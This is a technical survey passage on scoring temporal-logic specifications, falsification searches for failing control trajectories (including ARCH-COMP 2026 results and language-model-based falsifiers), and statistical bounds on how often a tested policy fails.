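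Time robustness measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. Donzé and Maler proposed the idea, and *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) developed it into two scores. In the synchronous score, the whole run shifts at once, while in the asynchronous score each elementary condition can shift by a different amount.

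Suppose a robot must be in view of at least one of two cameras at step 0. The first camera sees it at steps 0 and 1, and the second sees it at steps 1 to 4. The synchronous score is 4 because the robot would still be in view at step 0 if the whole run happened up to four steps earlier. The asynchronous score, which allows the times for each camera to shift separately, is only 1. If the robot's time in the first camera's view came two steps earlier and its time in the second's did not change, neither camera would see it at step 0. Rodionova and colleagues proved that the asynchronous score is never larger in absolute value than the synchronous one, and that both are sound.

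Time robustness suits deadlines and coordination between robots, but it doesn't measure spatial margin. Two robots that both arrive ten seconds early can get the same score even if one stops just inside the permitted area and the other stops at its centre. The scores are also not differentiable. Rodionova and colleagues maximise them with mixed-integer linear programming, which combines continuous quantities with yes-or-no choices. The synchronous version takes less computation.

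### The scale problem

The scores so far compared distances with distances. Masking gets worse when a formula mixes units. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, use this requirement for a car:

□[0,30] (¬(rpm > 4000) ∨ (speed > 20))

A specification requires a car to travel faster than 20 km/h whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). At each moment, the score is the larger of 4000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 3,000 rpm and 60 km/h, the two margins are 1,000 and 40, so the score is 1,000. If the car slows to 10 km/h, it meets one of the two conditions for a violation, but the score is still 1,000. A program searching for violations therefore cannot tell from the score that slowing down helped. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would raise the score to 60,000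 without any change in the car.

When "and" is scored by the smallest margin, a requirement with a small numerical margin can keep the score from reflecting the others. Suppose a car with five gears must always stay below gear 6 and below 130 km/h. In fifth gear the gear margin is 1, so the score is 1 whether the car is doing 100 km/h or 128. The speed limit is the only requirement the car can violate, but its speed doesn't affect the score until it is within 1 km/h of the limit.

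Formulas of this kind are still used as benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition with such a requirement: if engine speed stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, vehicle speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. If the engine peaks at 4,000 rpm and the car reaches 30 in those 4 seconds, the margins are 1,000 and 5, and the score is the larger of the two, 1,000.

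Normalisation divides each margin by a typical size for its quantity, which makes the margins comparable without changing the verdict. The result depends on the divisor. If engine speed ranges up to 6,000 rpm and vehicle speed up to 200 km/h, dividing by these ranges turns the margins of 1,000 and 40 into 0.17 and 0.2. Damera and colleagues divide by the thresholds in one of their experiments. Here that would give 0.25 and 2, and vehicle speed would now hide engine speed. Even with well-chosen ranges, the maximum returns only one of the two margins.

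Zhang and colleagues point out that interpreting "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication does not solve the problem either, and doubt that any fixed set of operations easily would. Their method searches for violations of one part of the formula at a time, so it never combines the two margins. It learns from the progress of the search which part to work on.

### QB-robustness

QB-robustness follows one chain of subformulas from the whole formula down to a single elementary condition. It scores that chain numerically and treats everything else as true or false. At an "or", the score is plus infinity if any other part is true. At an "and", it is minus infinity if any other part is false. Otherwise, the score in both cases is that of the part on the chain. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" takes the maximum, as usual.

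In the engine example, a chain that ends in the speed condition gives the lowest value of speed − 20 while the engine is above 4,000 rpm. A chain that ends in the engine condition gives the lowest value of 4000 − rpm while the car is at or below 20 km/h. Neither chain compares km/h with rpm. With either chain, a positive score implies that the run meets the requirement, and a negative score implies that it does not.

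The choice of chain affects how useful the score is. If the engine never exceeds 4,000 rpm, the speed chain gives plus infinity for every run, so the scores can't guide a search. In the gear example, the speed chain works well but the gear chain is useless. The falsifier ForeSee, which took part in the 2026 competition, learns which chain to use during its search.

A QB-robustness score also doesn't guarantee how much a trajectory can change without breaking the requirement. For example, in fifth gear at 100 km/h, the speed chain scores 30, although a change of one gear would break the requirement. QB-robustness supports "until" only in the special cases equivalent to "eventually" or "always".

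### Properties that no single score can combine

Each of these scores improves on the minimum in one respect and gives something up in another. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that some of these losses are unavoidable. They considered how a score should combine the margins of an "and", and showed that no rule can have all three of these properties:

- Soundness: the sign matches the verdict.
- Idempotence: if all the margins are equal, the score equals that margin.
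- Smoothness: the score has a continuous derivative everywhere.

The proof needs only two margins, a and b, with score S(a, b). If b is positive, the verdict changes when a crosses zero, so S must change sign there. Since S is continuous, S(0, b) = 0 for every positive b. Increasing b from zero while a stays at zero therefore leaves the score unchanged, so the slope of S with respect to b is zero at the origin. The same holds for a. When both slopes are zero, raising both margins from zero to a tiny amount ε changes a smooth function by much less than ε. But idempotence requires S(ε, ε) = ε, a contradiction.

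The minimum and AGM robustness are both sound and idempotent, but the minimum is not differentiable where margins tie, and AGM robustness jumps at the boundary between satisfaction and violation. The smooth minimum is not idempotent, so run C's five margins of 0.1 do not give a score of 0.1.

Varnai and Dimarogonas then relaxed the smoothness requirement to let the derivative jump where several margins tie for lowest. They also required that the order of the margins not matter, that the score lie between the lowest and highest margin, and that multiplying all margins by the same factor multiply the score by that factor. Another requirement, which they call shadow-lifting, is that when all the margins are equal, raising any one of them raises the score.

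A score can meet all of these requirements, but only if it sometimes falls when a margin improves. Suppose one margin is −1 and the other rises from −1. Shadow-lifting requires the score to rise at first, but Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that it must return to −1 as the second margin becomes very large, so it has to fall again. With the setting they used in their experiments, their own score is −1 for margins of −1 and −1, about −0.92 for margins of −1 and −0.6, and about −0.998 for margins of −1 and 1.

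Their score is a weighted average of the margins, with weights that fall quickly as a margin rises above the lowest one. On runs A, B and C it differs from the minimum by less than 0.001, so it barely separates A from C. Its purpose is to help learning programs make progress on several nearly equal conditions at once.

### Comparing scores on the same runs

Damera and colleagues tested several scores on the same runs in October 2026. The scores included generalised mean robustness, which is a successor to AGM robustness and has two adjustable exponents, and the team's new score based on the sparsemax operation.

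Sparsemax gives the lowest margin the most weight, reduces the weight linearly as margins rise, and gives zero weight to margins beyond a threshold. A correction then keeps the score at or below the true minimum. The error is at most γ/2 for a run of any length, where γ controls the smoothing. With γ = 0.2, runs A, B and C score 0.1, −0.1 and 0.02, all with the correct sign. Run C's score would stay positive even if the run continued for thousands of steps.

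In Damera and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated wheeled robot had to stay out of a red zone until it reached a green one, among other requirements. One run went 1.5 centimetres into the red zone and another stayed 30 centimetres away from it. They also used an optimisation program to find a low-effort run with a non-negative score, starting from the run that broke the rule. The last column gives the exact score of the run the program returned. All values are in metres except those for the generalised mean, which does not preserve distances.

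| Score | Run inside red zone | Run clear of red zone | Exact score of optimised run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −0.015 | 0.300 | not tested |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.024 | 0.357 | −0.058 |
| Log-sum-exp with error subtracted | −0.076 | 0.258 | 0.045 |
| Generalised mean, exponents 0 and 1 | −0.0001 | 1.69 | below 0.001 |
| Generalised mean, exponents −10 and 10 | −0.009 | 0.49 | below 0.001 |
| Sparsemax | −0.110 | 0.214 | 0.087 |

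The ordinary log-sum-exp score was positive for a run that broke the rule, and the optimiser then moved the robot further into the red zone, to a depth of 5.8 centimetres. The error came from the "until" operator. The robot was in the green zone at all 21 moments when it was allowed to arrive, and the earlier violation gave each of those moments the same negative score. The smooth maximum turned these 21 equal values into a positive one. The generalised mean had the right sign, but the runs optimised with it ended almost exactly on the boundary.

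The scores also differed in how much of their derivatives' weight fell on the violation. With log-sum-exp, the moments inside the red zone received 68 per cent of the weight when the robot waited 3 seconds beside the zone, but only 19 per cent when it waited 130 seconds, because the many harmless moments together outweighed them. With sparsemax, the share was 100 per cent in both cases.

This made a difference in a second experiment, in which a robot arm had to avoid a zone reserved for a person's hand. The optimiser typically found a run that met the specification after one or two updates with sparsemax, but after between 4.5 and 19.5 with the corrected log-sum-exp, which took more updates for longer runs. One setting of the generalised mean was as fast as sparsemax.

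Sparsemax underestimates the exact score, so it can reject runs that are safe by a small margin. In 3 of 32 cases with the longest runs, the optimiser never reached a non-negative sparsemax score. Sparsemax also gives zero weight to a moment just beyond the threshold, even if that moment is about to become critical. A follow-up paper, *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026), used these zero weights to skip calculations, which made optimisation up to 27 times faster than with the corrected log-sum-exp on a task with two robot arms. Both papers plan individual runs using a known model of the robot, which is an easier problem than training a policy.

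### Choosing a score

The plain minimum and maximum have the strongest case for verdicts. Unless the score is zero, its sign is always right. Its size gives a guaranteed tolerance, and no smoothing setting can change the result. The minimum and maximum cannot separate run A from run C, but this does not matter for a verdict because both are safe. An engineer who wants to rank safe runs can first discard those with a negative minimum and then compare the rest by an average. Even the plain average is then harmless, because run B has been discarded.

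Other scores can help with optimisation, depending on the method. Smoothing helps programs that use derivatives, as the sparsemax experiments show, but may not help programs that only try inputs and compare results. Jeannin and colleagues counted how many attempts a search tool took to find a violation under five different scores. On a simulated projectile, the search took 26 attempts with the minimum and maximum, the same as with an additive score. On a robot path-planning problem, it took 55 with the minimum and maximum, the fewest of the five. With a score that gave only the verdict, it took 127 and 178 attempts on these two problems. With TeLEx, a graded score that favours a tight fit to the requirement over a large margin, it took 350 and 358. This is limited evidence, since there were only four test problems and two were very easy, but none of the alternatives beat the minimum and maximum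 on any of them.

An engineer can find a run with one score and judge it with another. *ScanSTL* (2026), a program for computing STL scores in parallel, keeps its smooth functions separate from its exact evaluator. In the red-zone experiment, recalculating the exact score revealed the 5.8-centimetre violation that the log-sum-exp constraint had allowed.

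## Search experiments that look for a failing trajectory

In falsification, a program searches for a failing trajectory by minimising the score, trying to push it below zero. If two runs are both safe, the program can continue from the one with the lower score.

### How falsification works

A falsifier repeats the same few steps:

- It describes each possible trial by a short list of numbers. These can be a starting state, such as a robot's position and speed, or the values of an input at fixed moments, with a rule for filling in the time between them.
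- A simulator runs the policy or control system from that start and with those inputs.
- A monitor calculates the score of the resulting trajectory.
- If the score is negative, the search stops and reports a counterexample. Otherwise, an optimiser uses the scores so far to propose the next trial.

The search also stops when it has used up its budget, which is usually a maximum number of simulations.

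Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues work through these steps on AT1, a standard benchmark in which a simulated car with an automatic transmission must stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. The score is 120 minus the highest speed in that period. The car always starts at rest, so only the pedal inputs vary. Seven numbers between 0 and 100 set the throttle and three numbers between 0 and 325 set the brake, at evenly spaced moments of a 50-second run. Smooth curves connect these values, so ten numbers describe a whole run.

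One input has full throttle at the first three of the seven moments, then none, and no braking. The third moment comes at 16.7 seconds, so the throttle is already falling when the 20 seconds end. The car reaches 119.6 within that time, and the run scores +0.42. With full throttle at all seven moments, the car reaches 120.2 and the run scores −0.21, so this input is a counterexample.

Violations of AT1 are rare because several input values have to be extreme at once. If the first three throttle values must lie in the top tenth of their range and the first two brake values in the bottom tenth, a random input meets all five conditions once in 100,000 attempts on average. A search that uses the score can reach a violation in stages, because more throttle or less braking lowers the score even while the car's speed is far below 120.

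The exact score is not smooth and many simulators provide no derivatives, so most falsifiers use methods that only need the scores themselves.

### The main kinds of search

Simulated annealing starts with a random input and repeatedly changes it a little. If a change lowers the score, the search keeps it. If a change raises the score by Δ, the search keeps it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls over time. The search accepts a rise of 0.5 with a probability of 61 per cent at T = 1 but less than 1 per cent at T = 0.1. Accepting some increases early lets the search leave a local minimum, where every small change raises the score. Evolutionary methods keep the lowest-scoring inputs from a group and create new ones by altering or combining them.

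Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulations. It uses the trials so far to estimate the score of untried inputs and the uncertainty of each estimate. It then tries an input that is likely to score low or whose score is very uncertain. One such tool, ConBO-LS, starts by sampling 100 inputs and then chooses further ones one at a time. A related method, Part-X, also estimates the share of all inputs that fail.

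Other tools search a surrogate, a faster model that stands in for the simulator. When they find a failure, they check it in the real simulator, and they use false alarms to improve the surrogate. ARIsTEO fits a simple equation to recorded inputs and outputs, while FlexiFal trains a decision tree to predict the score. FReaK learns a linear model and calculates which of the model's trajectories has the lowest score. FalCAuN divides inputs and outputs into a few levels and learns a finite-state machine, which a model checker can search for violations.

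Tree search treats the problem as a series of branching choices and divides its effort between promising branches and rarely tried ones. ForeSee applies tree search to the parts of the formula, which helps with the scale problem. After choosing a part, it uses an evolutionary method to look for inputs that violate that part.

Reinforcement learning can also search for failing trajectories. The learner chooses the next stretch of input during the run and receives a reward for bringing the system closer to a violation. In CRLFal (2026), the reward at each step depends on how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation, so the learner gets feedback before the run ends.

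The newest search methods use language models. A program sends the model the requirement, a description of the inputs and the scores of earlier runs, and the model returns new input values. GLLMPro gets up to eight inputs at a time from GPT-5. LLM-Falsifier, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues developed, gets one at a time. Its prompt also includes the critical time of each earlier run, which is the moment that determined the run's score.

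### The ARCH-COMP 2026 competition

Eight tools took part in the 2026 falsification competition that Khandait and colleagues describe. Because most searches involve chance, each team had to run its tool ten times on each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run. The organisers also included uniform random sampling, which ignores the score when choosing inputs. Teams chose the form of the input signals in one round and had to use a fixed format in the other, usually signals that stay constant between set times.

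The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten, with the average number of simulations in those runs in brackets. The results come from the round with free input signals, except those for CRLFal, which competed only in the fixed format.

| Requirement | Random sampling | ConBO-LS | ForeSee | CRLFal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: speed below 120 for 20 seconds (AT1) | 0 | 0 | 8 (473) | 10 (31) |
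| Car: engine speed below 4,750 for 10 seconds | 10 (8) | 10 (10) | 7 (52) | 10 (21) |
| Line of five cars: last gap must keep returning to 8 or more | 0 | 0 | 8 (523) | 8 (44) |
| Magnet: settles to within about 3 per cent of its target | 10 (39) | 10 (367) | 10 (73) | not entered |
| Magnet: settles to within about 4 per cent of its target | 0 | 0 | 9 (326) | not entered |
| Steam condenser: pressure between 87 and 87.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not entered |

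Random sampling competes well with guided search when failures are common. It found a violation of the engine-speed requirement after eight simulations on average, fewer than any of the three guided tools in the table needed. But on AT1, it found no violation in 15,000 simulations. CRLFal was the most consistent tool on the car benchmarks, succeeding in 158 of 160 runs on 16 requirements, even though its team limited each run to 100 simulations.

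Knowing roughly what a failing trajectory looks like did not always help find one. For AT1, the annealing tool ATheNA used an additional hand-written score that rewarded high throttle and light braking, but it found no violation in any of its ten runs.

The magnet and steam condenser benchmarks have neural network controllers. The magnet's controller moves a levitating magnet to a target position. Whenever the magnet is too far from the target, it must soon return to within the tolerance and stay there for a short time. With a tolerance of about 3 per cent, random sampling needed fewer simulations than ForeSee or ConBO-LS, although ConBO-LS was working on several requirements at once. With a slightly larger tolerance of 4 per cent, random sampling found no violation in any of its ten runs, while ForeSee still succeeded in nine.

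No tool found a violation of the steam condenser requirement in 2026, but violations exist. FReaK, which did not compete in 2026, found one in each of its ten runs in 2025, after 45 simulations on average.

The organisers reran the submitted inputs in an independent checker to test whether each input was within the permitted range and whether the run broke the requirement. The checker did not confirm some of FalCAuN's results, including results on the five-car requirement in the table. FalCAuN evaluates formulas only at discrete points in time. If a gap must eventually reach 8 and does so only between two of those points, FalCAuN reports a violation that did not happen.

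The checker can also reject a genuine result. One benchmark requires the throttle angle to stay below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO used inputs just below this limit, but they were rounded to 61.2 in the results file, so the checker rejected them. The checker did not yet support every benchmark, so some reported failures were not independently confirmed.

### How a language model compares with other tools

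In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested LLM-Falsifier on 21 requirements from the competition, using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. They compared it with random sampling and the best 2025 tools, ranking them by the number of successful runs out of ten, then by the average number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 of the 21 requirements, including two ties.

On AT1 it needed one simulation in every run, compared with an average of 4.8 for FReaK, the best of the 2025 tools. It also succeeded on the first attempt in every run on five other requirements. A purely numerical method can succeed on its first attempt only by luck, because it has no information before then.

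An experiment with the smaller GPT-5 nano shows that, on AT1, most of this advantage comes from information about what the pedals do. When the prompt contained only numbered inputs and their scores, the model found a violation of AT1 in nine of ten runs, after an average of 25.2 simulations. When the researchers added the requirement and the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed", it succeeded in all ten runs, after an average of 1.4 simulations. The model may also have seen these benchmarks in training, since reports on earlier competitions have been online for years.

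The extra information sometimes lowered the success rate. On one requirement for the line of five cars, GPT-5 nano succeeded in all ten runs when the prompt contained only numbers, but in only five when it also included the names and the formula.

LLM-Falsifier found no violation on four requirements: two about gear changes, one about the steam condenser, and the 4 per cent magnet requirement. Gears are whole numbers, so the score for a gear requirement can take only a few values. Most changes to the input leave the score the same, so the search gets no sign of progress.

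To save money, the researchers limited LLM-Falsifier to 100 simulations per run, while the competition tools had 1,500, which could explain some of its failures. In the few runs where random sampling broke the two gear requirements, it needed more than 900 simulations on average. But the limit does not explain the result on the 3 per cent magnet requirement, where LLM-Falsifier succeeded in one run and random sampling in all ten. Random sampling needed an average of 39 simulations per success, so it would find a violation within 100 simulations about 93 per cent of the time. The input is the magnet's target position, and it is hard to tell from its name which sequence of targets will make the controller fail.

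GLLMPro's results in the 2026 competition were similarly mixed. Its first simulation violated AT1 in all ten runs, but it needed an average of 161 simulations to violate one of the gear requirements, compared with 48 for random sampling.

A search that uses fewer simulations is not always faster. Each step on the car benchmark took about 82 seconds with GPT-5 mini, so a language model is most useful when each simulation is slow or expensive.

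### Why reward is a poor guide for well-trained policies

Many methods for testing reinforcement learning policies use the reward to guide the search, because failed runs tend to have low rewards. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) points out that this stops working once a policy is well trained. In CartPole, every successful run earns the same reward, so the reward can't be used to identify which one came closest to failing.

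A satisfaction function separates runs that earn the same reward. If the pole may lean up to 12 degrees, a run in which it leans at most 3 degrees has an angle margin of 9 degrees, while a run in which it leans as far as 11.5 degrees has a margin of 0.5 degrees. Both earn full reward, but the second is a much better place to continue the search. Where the reward also depends on speed or energy use, a search for low reward can find runs that are slow or wasteful but safe.

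Lin and colleagues' method, PRT, starts from the idea that policies fail more often on harder tasks, and that people can often tell which tasks are hard. In CartPole, for example, a high initial speed makes the task harder. PRT uses this knowledge instead of reward or a safety score. Because a policy can pass a hard test and fail an easier one, PRT also spreads its tests across the whole range of starting conditions.

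PRT favours starting conditions that are far from those it has already tested. Suppose a starting condition ranges from 0 to 1 and PRT has already tested 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. PRT favours values near 1, because 1 is furthest from its nearest tested value, at a distance of 0.3. After that it favours values near 0.5. This procedure tests the ends of a range early. If the hardest tasks lie elsewhere, a tester can shift the pattern so that PRT covers them first.

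Lin and colleagues compared PRT with random testing and four other methods on four benchmarks. PRT was among the fastest to find a first failure, and it required less than half as much testing effort as random testing.

### Proxy programs for neural controllers

A satisfaction function can guide the search even when a policy earns high rewards, but running a large neural network thousands of times is slow. In *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that the neural controller accounted for 79 per cent of a standard search's running time on a self-driving benchmark.

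The tool Synthify replaces the network with a proxy program, a simple formula that imitates it. For the self-driving car, the formula sets the steering to about 0.21 times the heading angle, minus 0.31 times the distance from the centre line, minus 0.27. Synthify uses simulated annealing to look for failures with this formula in control, then repeats each failing run with the real network. If the real network stays safe, Synthify adjusts the formula to match it more closely.

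Shi and colleagues tested Synthify on eight systems, including an inverted pendulum, a quadcopter and lines of four and eight cars. Other researchers had trained the systems' controllers by reinforcement learning. The baseline was PSY-TaLiRo, an established falsifier, which ran simulated annealing on the real network. Shi and colleagues gave each tool 50 attempts per system and repeated the experiment ten times.

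Synthify found a violation in every attempt. PSY-TaLiRo succeeded in 54.5 per cent of attempts on average, but never on the pendulum, the lane-keeping car or the line of eight cars. An engineer using only PSY-TaLiRo would have seen 500 unsuccessful attempts on each of these three systems and might have concluded that they were safe. In a separate test with a ten-minute limit, Synthify found 330 violations per system on average and PSY-TaLiRo found 42.

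Synthify's perfect record partly reflects the choice of systems. Shi and colleagues started with 15 systems and left out seven because the controllers in those seven had never broken a safety requirement in earlier experiments. The results therefore do not show how well Synthify finds very rare failures.

The experiment also showed a weakness in searching for the lowest score across several conditions. The self-driving car had to keep its heading angle and its distance from the centre line within limits. PSY-TaLiRo found violations of the heading limits but none of the distance limits, because the search kept returning to the condition that was easiest to break. Synthify works on one condition at a time and usually picks it at random. Across the eight systems, it found violations of 84 per cent of the individual conditions, compared with 35 per cent for PSY-TaLiRo.

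### Searches that use records of earlier runs

A trained policy usually comes with records of earlier runs, which can show where to look for failures. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) uses such records to build a small graph of a policy's behaviour, which the model checker Storm then searches for unsafe paths. A falsifier starts new runs from the states with the highest estimated risk and shifts states towards regions that the records cover poorly.

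Le and colleagues tested this on three tasks. In two of them, Maze and Navigation2, the policy had to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. In the third, it chose insulin doses to keep a simulated patient's blood sugar between 65 and 105 milligrams per decilitre. The falsifier could run up to 100 episodes per task. The baselines were DRLFuzz, which alters states to find risky ones, and a search that favours unfamiliar states.

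On its own, Storm found 5 to 11 violations per task. The guided search reported 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2, more than either baseline. On the insulin task, DRLFuzz reported the most, 100. After Le and colleagues added a safety filter that overrides risky actions, the guided search still reported 63 violations in Maze and 57 in Navigation2, while Storm no longer found any in either task.

These numbers count reported violations, not confirmed failures. The search reports a violation when a learned model predicts a high enough risk, even if the policy has not yet hit anything. It also alters states in the middle of a run, and the policy might never reach the altered states by itself. To confirm a violation, a tester would have to find an allowed starting state from which the unaltered policy breaks the requirement.

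INDAGO, an earlier tool, uses training logs to predict from a test's settings whether the policy will fail. According to *FairTest* (2026), INDAGO detects 50 per cent more failures than earlier methods. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further and train a model to imitate both the policy and its environment. Their tool simulates each proposed test many times in this model and runs only the most promising ones in the real simulator.

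Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with earlier surrogates, giving each the same number of checks in the real simulator. On average, DreamTest's best version found 29 per cent more new failures than the strongest competitor for automated parking, 22 per cent more for a walking humanoid and 79 per cent more for a self-driving car.

They counted only new failures because some earlier searches started from known failures and could find them again. Training logs can also be out of date, since the policy may have improved after a recorded failure. When Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 parking tests with the final policy, 71 recorded failures had become successes and 20 recorded successes had become failures. The failure rate fell from 2.6 to 1.4 per cent. A failure in the training log is therefore a good place to start a search, but it is a counterexample to the final policy only if that policy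 also fails the test.

### What a counterexample proves

One counterexample refutes the claim that a policy is always safe in the simulator. The trajectory must start from an allowed state and use allowed inputs, the policy must choose every action, and the exact score must be negative. If the environment involves chance, a single failure still refutes "always safe" but not "safe in 99.9 per cent of runs".

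The real system may not fail where the simulated one does if the simulator is inaccurate. Suppose the simulated speed in AT1 can be wrong by up to 0.5. The input that scored −0.21 might then keep a real car below 120, and the input that scored +0.42 might take it above. A falsifier stops at the first negative score, so it often returns a narrow violation like the −0.21. Continuing the search can find a lower score, which would remain a violation even with a larger simulator error. This error bound has to include errors that build up over the whole run.

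A counterexample can also be valid but implausible. The AT benchmark allows full throttle and full braking at the same time, which few drivers would try. If such inputs do not matter, the engineer can exclude them from the allowed set, but the safety claim then no longer covers them. Shi and colleagues searched only within the ranges of states used in training, so the failures they found cannot be dismissed as cases the controllers were never meant to handle.

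The problem is more serious when a search deliberately moves away from the recorded data. On the insulin task, Le and colleagues measured how far the reported violations lay from that data. The distance was 5.8 for DRLFuzz, more than 49 for their own method and 534 for a version that altered states more often. They present this as evidence that their method finds new kinds of failure, but it could also mean that some altered states describe patients who could not exist.

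Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, tried to measure realism directly. They trained an attacking car to make other cars crash without crashing itself. The other cars used conventional software for cruise control and lane changes. Their baseline was cross-entropy sampling, which gradually concentrates its random samples on the most successful inputs.

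On a road with several lanes, the trained attacker caused about 155 crashes in 1,000 simulations, compared with 118 for the baseline. In a single lane, the attacker caused 104 and the baseline caused 528. The attacker's simulations took at least twice as long, so the baseline found more failures per hour in both settings.

Chang and colleagues then compared the attacks with the behaviour of a driver not trying to cause a crash. The trained attacker was closer to normal driving in both settings, but the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated experiments. Their evidence that reinforcement learning finds more realistic failures is therefore weak.

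### What an unsuccessful search means

If a search finds no failure, we can be certain only that the runs it tried were safe. How strongly this suggests that other runs are safe depends on the search budget, how the search represents inputs, and the shape of the scoring function.

A larger budget helps, but a single search can fail even when violations are within reach. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* selects test formulas that simulated annealing could break in 55 to 90 per cent of runs, so the other 10 to 45 per cent missed violations that existed. If each search has a 55 per cent chance of success, three independent searches will all fail about 9 per cent of the time. The paper also records when a search went 300 steps without improving its lowest score, a sign that it may be stuck in a local minimum. Starting again from a different input is then often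 a better use of the budget than continuing.

The description of the inputs determines which failures a search can find. One AT requirement says that after shifting into first gear, the car must stay in it for at least 2.5 seconds. In the free-format round of ARCH-COMP, random sampling found a violation in only one of ten runs, after 923 simulations. In the fixed format, which allows abrupt pedal changes every five seconds, it found one in all ten runs, after about 20 simulations on average. On the 3 per cent magnet requirement, the fixed format instead raised the average from 39 simulations to 277.

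FalCAuN used only three throttle values (0, 50 and 100) and two brake values (0 and 325) for the car. This makes a violation of AT1 easier to find, because full throttle without braking is one of only six combinations to try. But FalCAuN could not find a failure that required a throttle of 70, no matter how many simulations it ran.

A guided search needs differences in score to follow. The gear requirements provide few, and when a formula mixes units, one quantity can hide progress in another. Lin and colleagues found that failures sometimes form large blocks of neighbouring starting states and sometimes occur at single points. If every state around an isolated failure has a comfortable margin, the scores nearby don't indicate the failure, and a guided search may do no better than a random one.

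A report that a search found no failures means little unless the tester also gives the number of simulations, the permitted inputs and the search method. The tester can also run the same search on a similar policy with a known, rare failure. If the search misses that failure, finding none in the new policy is weak evidence of safety. The result is more reassuring if the search reliably finds the known failure, although the new policy may still fail in a way that is harder to find.

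## Sampling studies that bound how often a policy fails

Random sampling often finds fewer failures than a guided search, but it lets a tester set an upper limit on how often the policy fails, even when no sampled run fails. The tester draws starting states and disturbances at random from a stated distribution, runs the policy, scores each trajectory and calculates the limit from the scores. The limit applies to that distribution.

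### Four ways to summarise the scores

Studies of this kind make different claims, depending on how they summarise the scores:

- The satisfaction rate is the share of runs with a non-negative score.
- A lower quantile is a score that most runs reach. For example, 95 per cent of runs score at or above the 5 per cent quantile.
- The mean score is the average over all runs.
- Tail risk describes the worst runs, for example by the average of the lowest 1 per cent of scores.

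Suppose a robot must stay out of a closed area. The score for each run is the robot's smallest distance from the area in metres or, if it enters, its greatest depth inside, written as a negative number. The robot makes 1,000 runs under each of two policies. Policy P scores 0.5 in 990 runs and −0.1 in the other ten, while policy Q scores 0.5 in 995 runs and −2 in the other five.

| | Policy P | Policy Q |
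|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rate | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| 5 per cent quantile | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean score | 0.494 | 0.488 |
| Average of the lowest 1 per cent | −0.1 | −0.75 |

Q fails half as often as P, but its failures are twenty times as severe. Q has the better satisfaction rate, P has a much better tail average, and the 5 per cent quantile doesn't separate them. The mean is the least useful of the four measures for safety, because a policy that often fails can still have a high mean.

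### The bound from runs without a failure

If a policy fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, all n runs succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5 per cent, 100 runs would all succeed only 0.6 per cent of the time, so 100 clean runs are strong evidence that p is lower. With p at 1 per cent they would all succeed 37 per cent of the time, so the same result does not rule that value out. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result has a probability of exactly 5 per cent:

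(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a policy completes 100 independent runs without violating the specification, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 2.95 per cent. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent takes 299 runs without a violation, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes 2,995.

The 95 per cent confidence level means that, among policies that fail more often than the bound, fewer than one in twenty would pass the test. It is not the probability that a particular policy meets the bound, which also depends on how common safe policies were before testing.

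A test with a failure still gives a bound, but a weaker one. With one failure in 100 runs, the tester adds the probability of exactly one failure to the left side of the equation, and the bound rises to 4.7 per cent.

The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance and count all of them. Testing many policies weakens the result. If 20 policies each fail 1 per cent of the time, on average one of them will complete 299 runs without a failure by luck. Limiting each policy's chance of passing wrongly to 0.25 per cent keeps the chance that any of them does so to at most 5 per cent, but requires 597 clean runs per policy.

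### A bound on the score of the next run

The zero-failure bound uses only the signs of the scores. Conformal prediction, a statistical method based on ranking, also uses their sizes. The tester runs the policy n times, sorts these calibration scores and considers one more run. If nothing distinguishes the new run from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the k-th smallest calibration score only if it takes one of the k lowest places, so

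P(new score < k-th smallest calibration score) ≤ k/(n + 1).

With n = 99 and k = 5, the probability that the next run scores below the fifth-lowest of the 99 scores is at most 5 per cent. If that fifth-lowest score is 0.08 metres, the probability is at least 95 per cent that the next run will meet the requirement with at least 8 centimetres to spare. The zero-failure bound could not establish this margin.

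High coverage needs many runs because the lowest rank is k = 1. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) gives the minimum number of runs as (1 − δ)/δ for a failure probability δ, which is 19 runs for 95 per cent coverage, 99 for 99 per cent and 999 for 99.9 per cent.

The argument requires the n + 1 scores to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability, but it requires no assumption about the shape of their distribution. Independent runs of one policy under the same conditions are exchangeable. This property fails if the calibration runs come from calm days and the new run comes from a windy day.

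The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. If many testers each drew 99 calibration runs and one new run, at most 5 per cent of the new runs would score below their tester's threshold. But one tester may draw 99 unusually good runs and set the threshold too high. Hsu and Tsukamoto explain that the true coverage for a fixed calibration set follows a beta distribution. With n = 99 and k = 5, about one tester in twenty gets a threshold that more than 9 per cent of future runs will score below.

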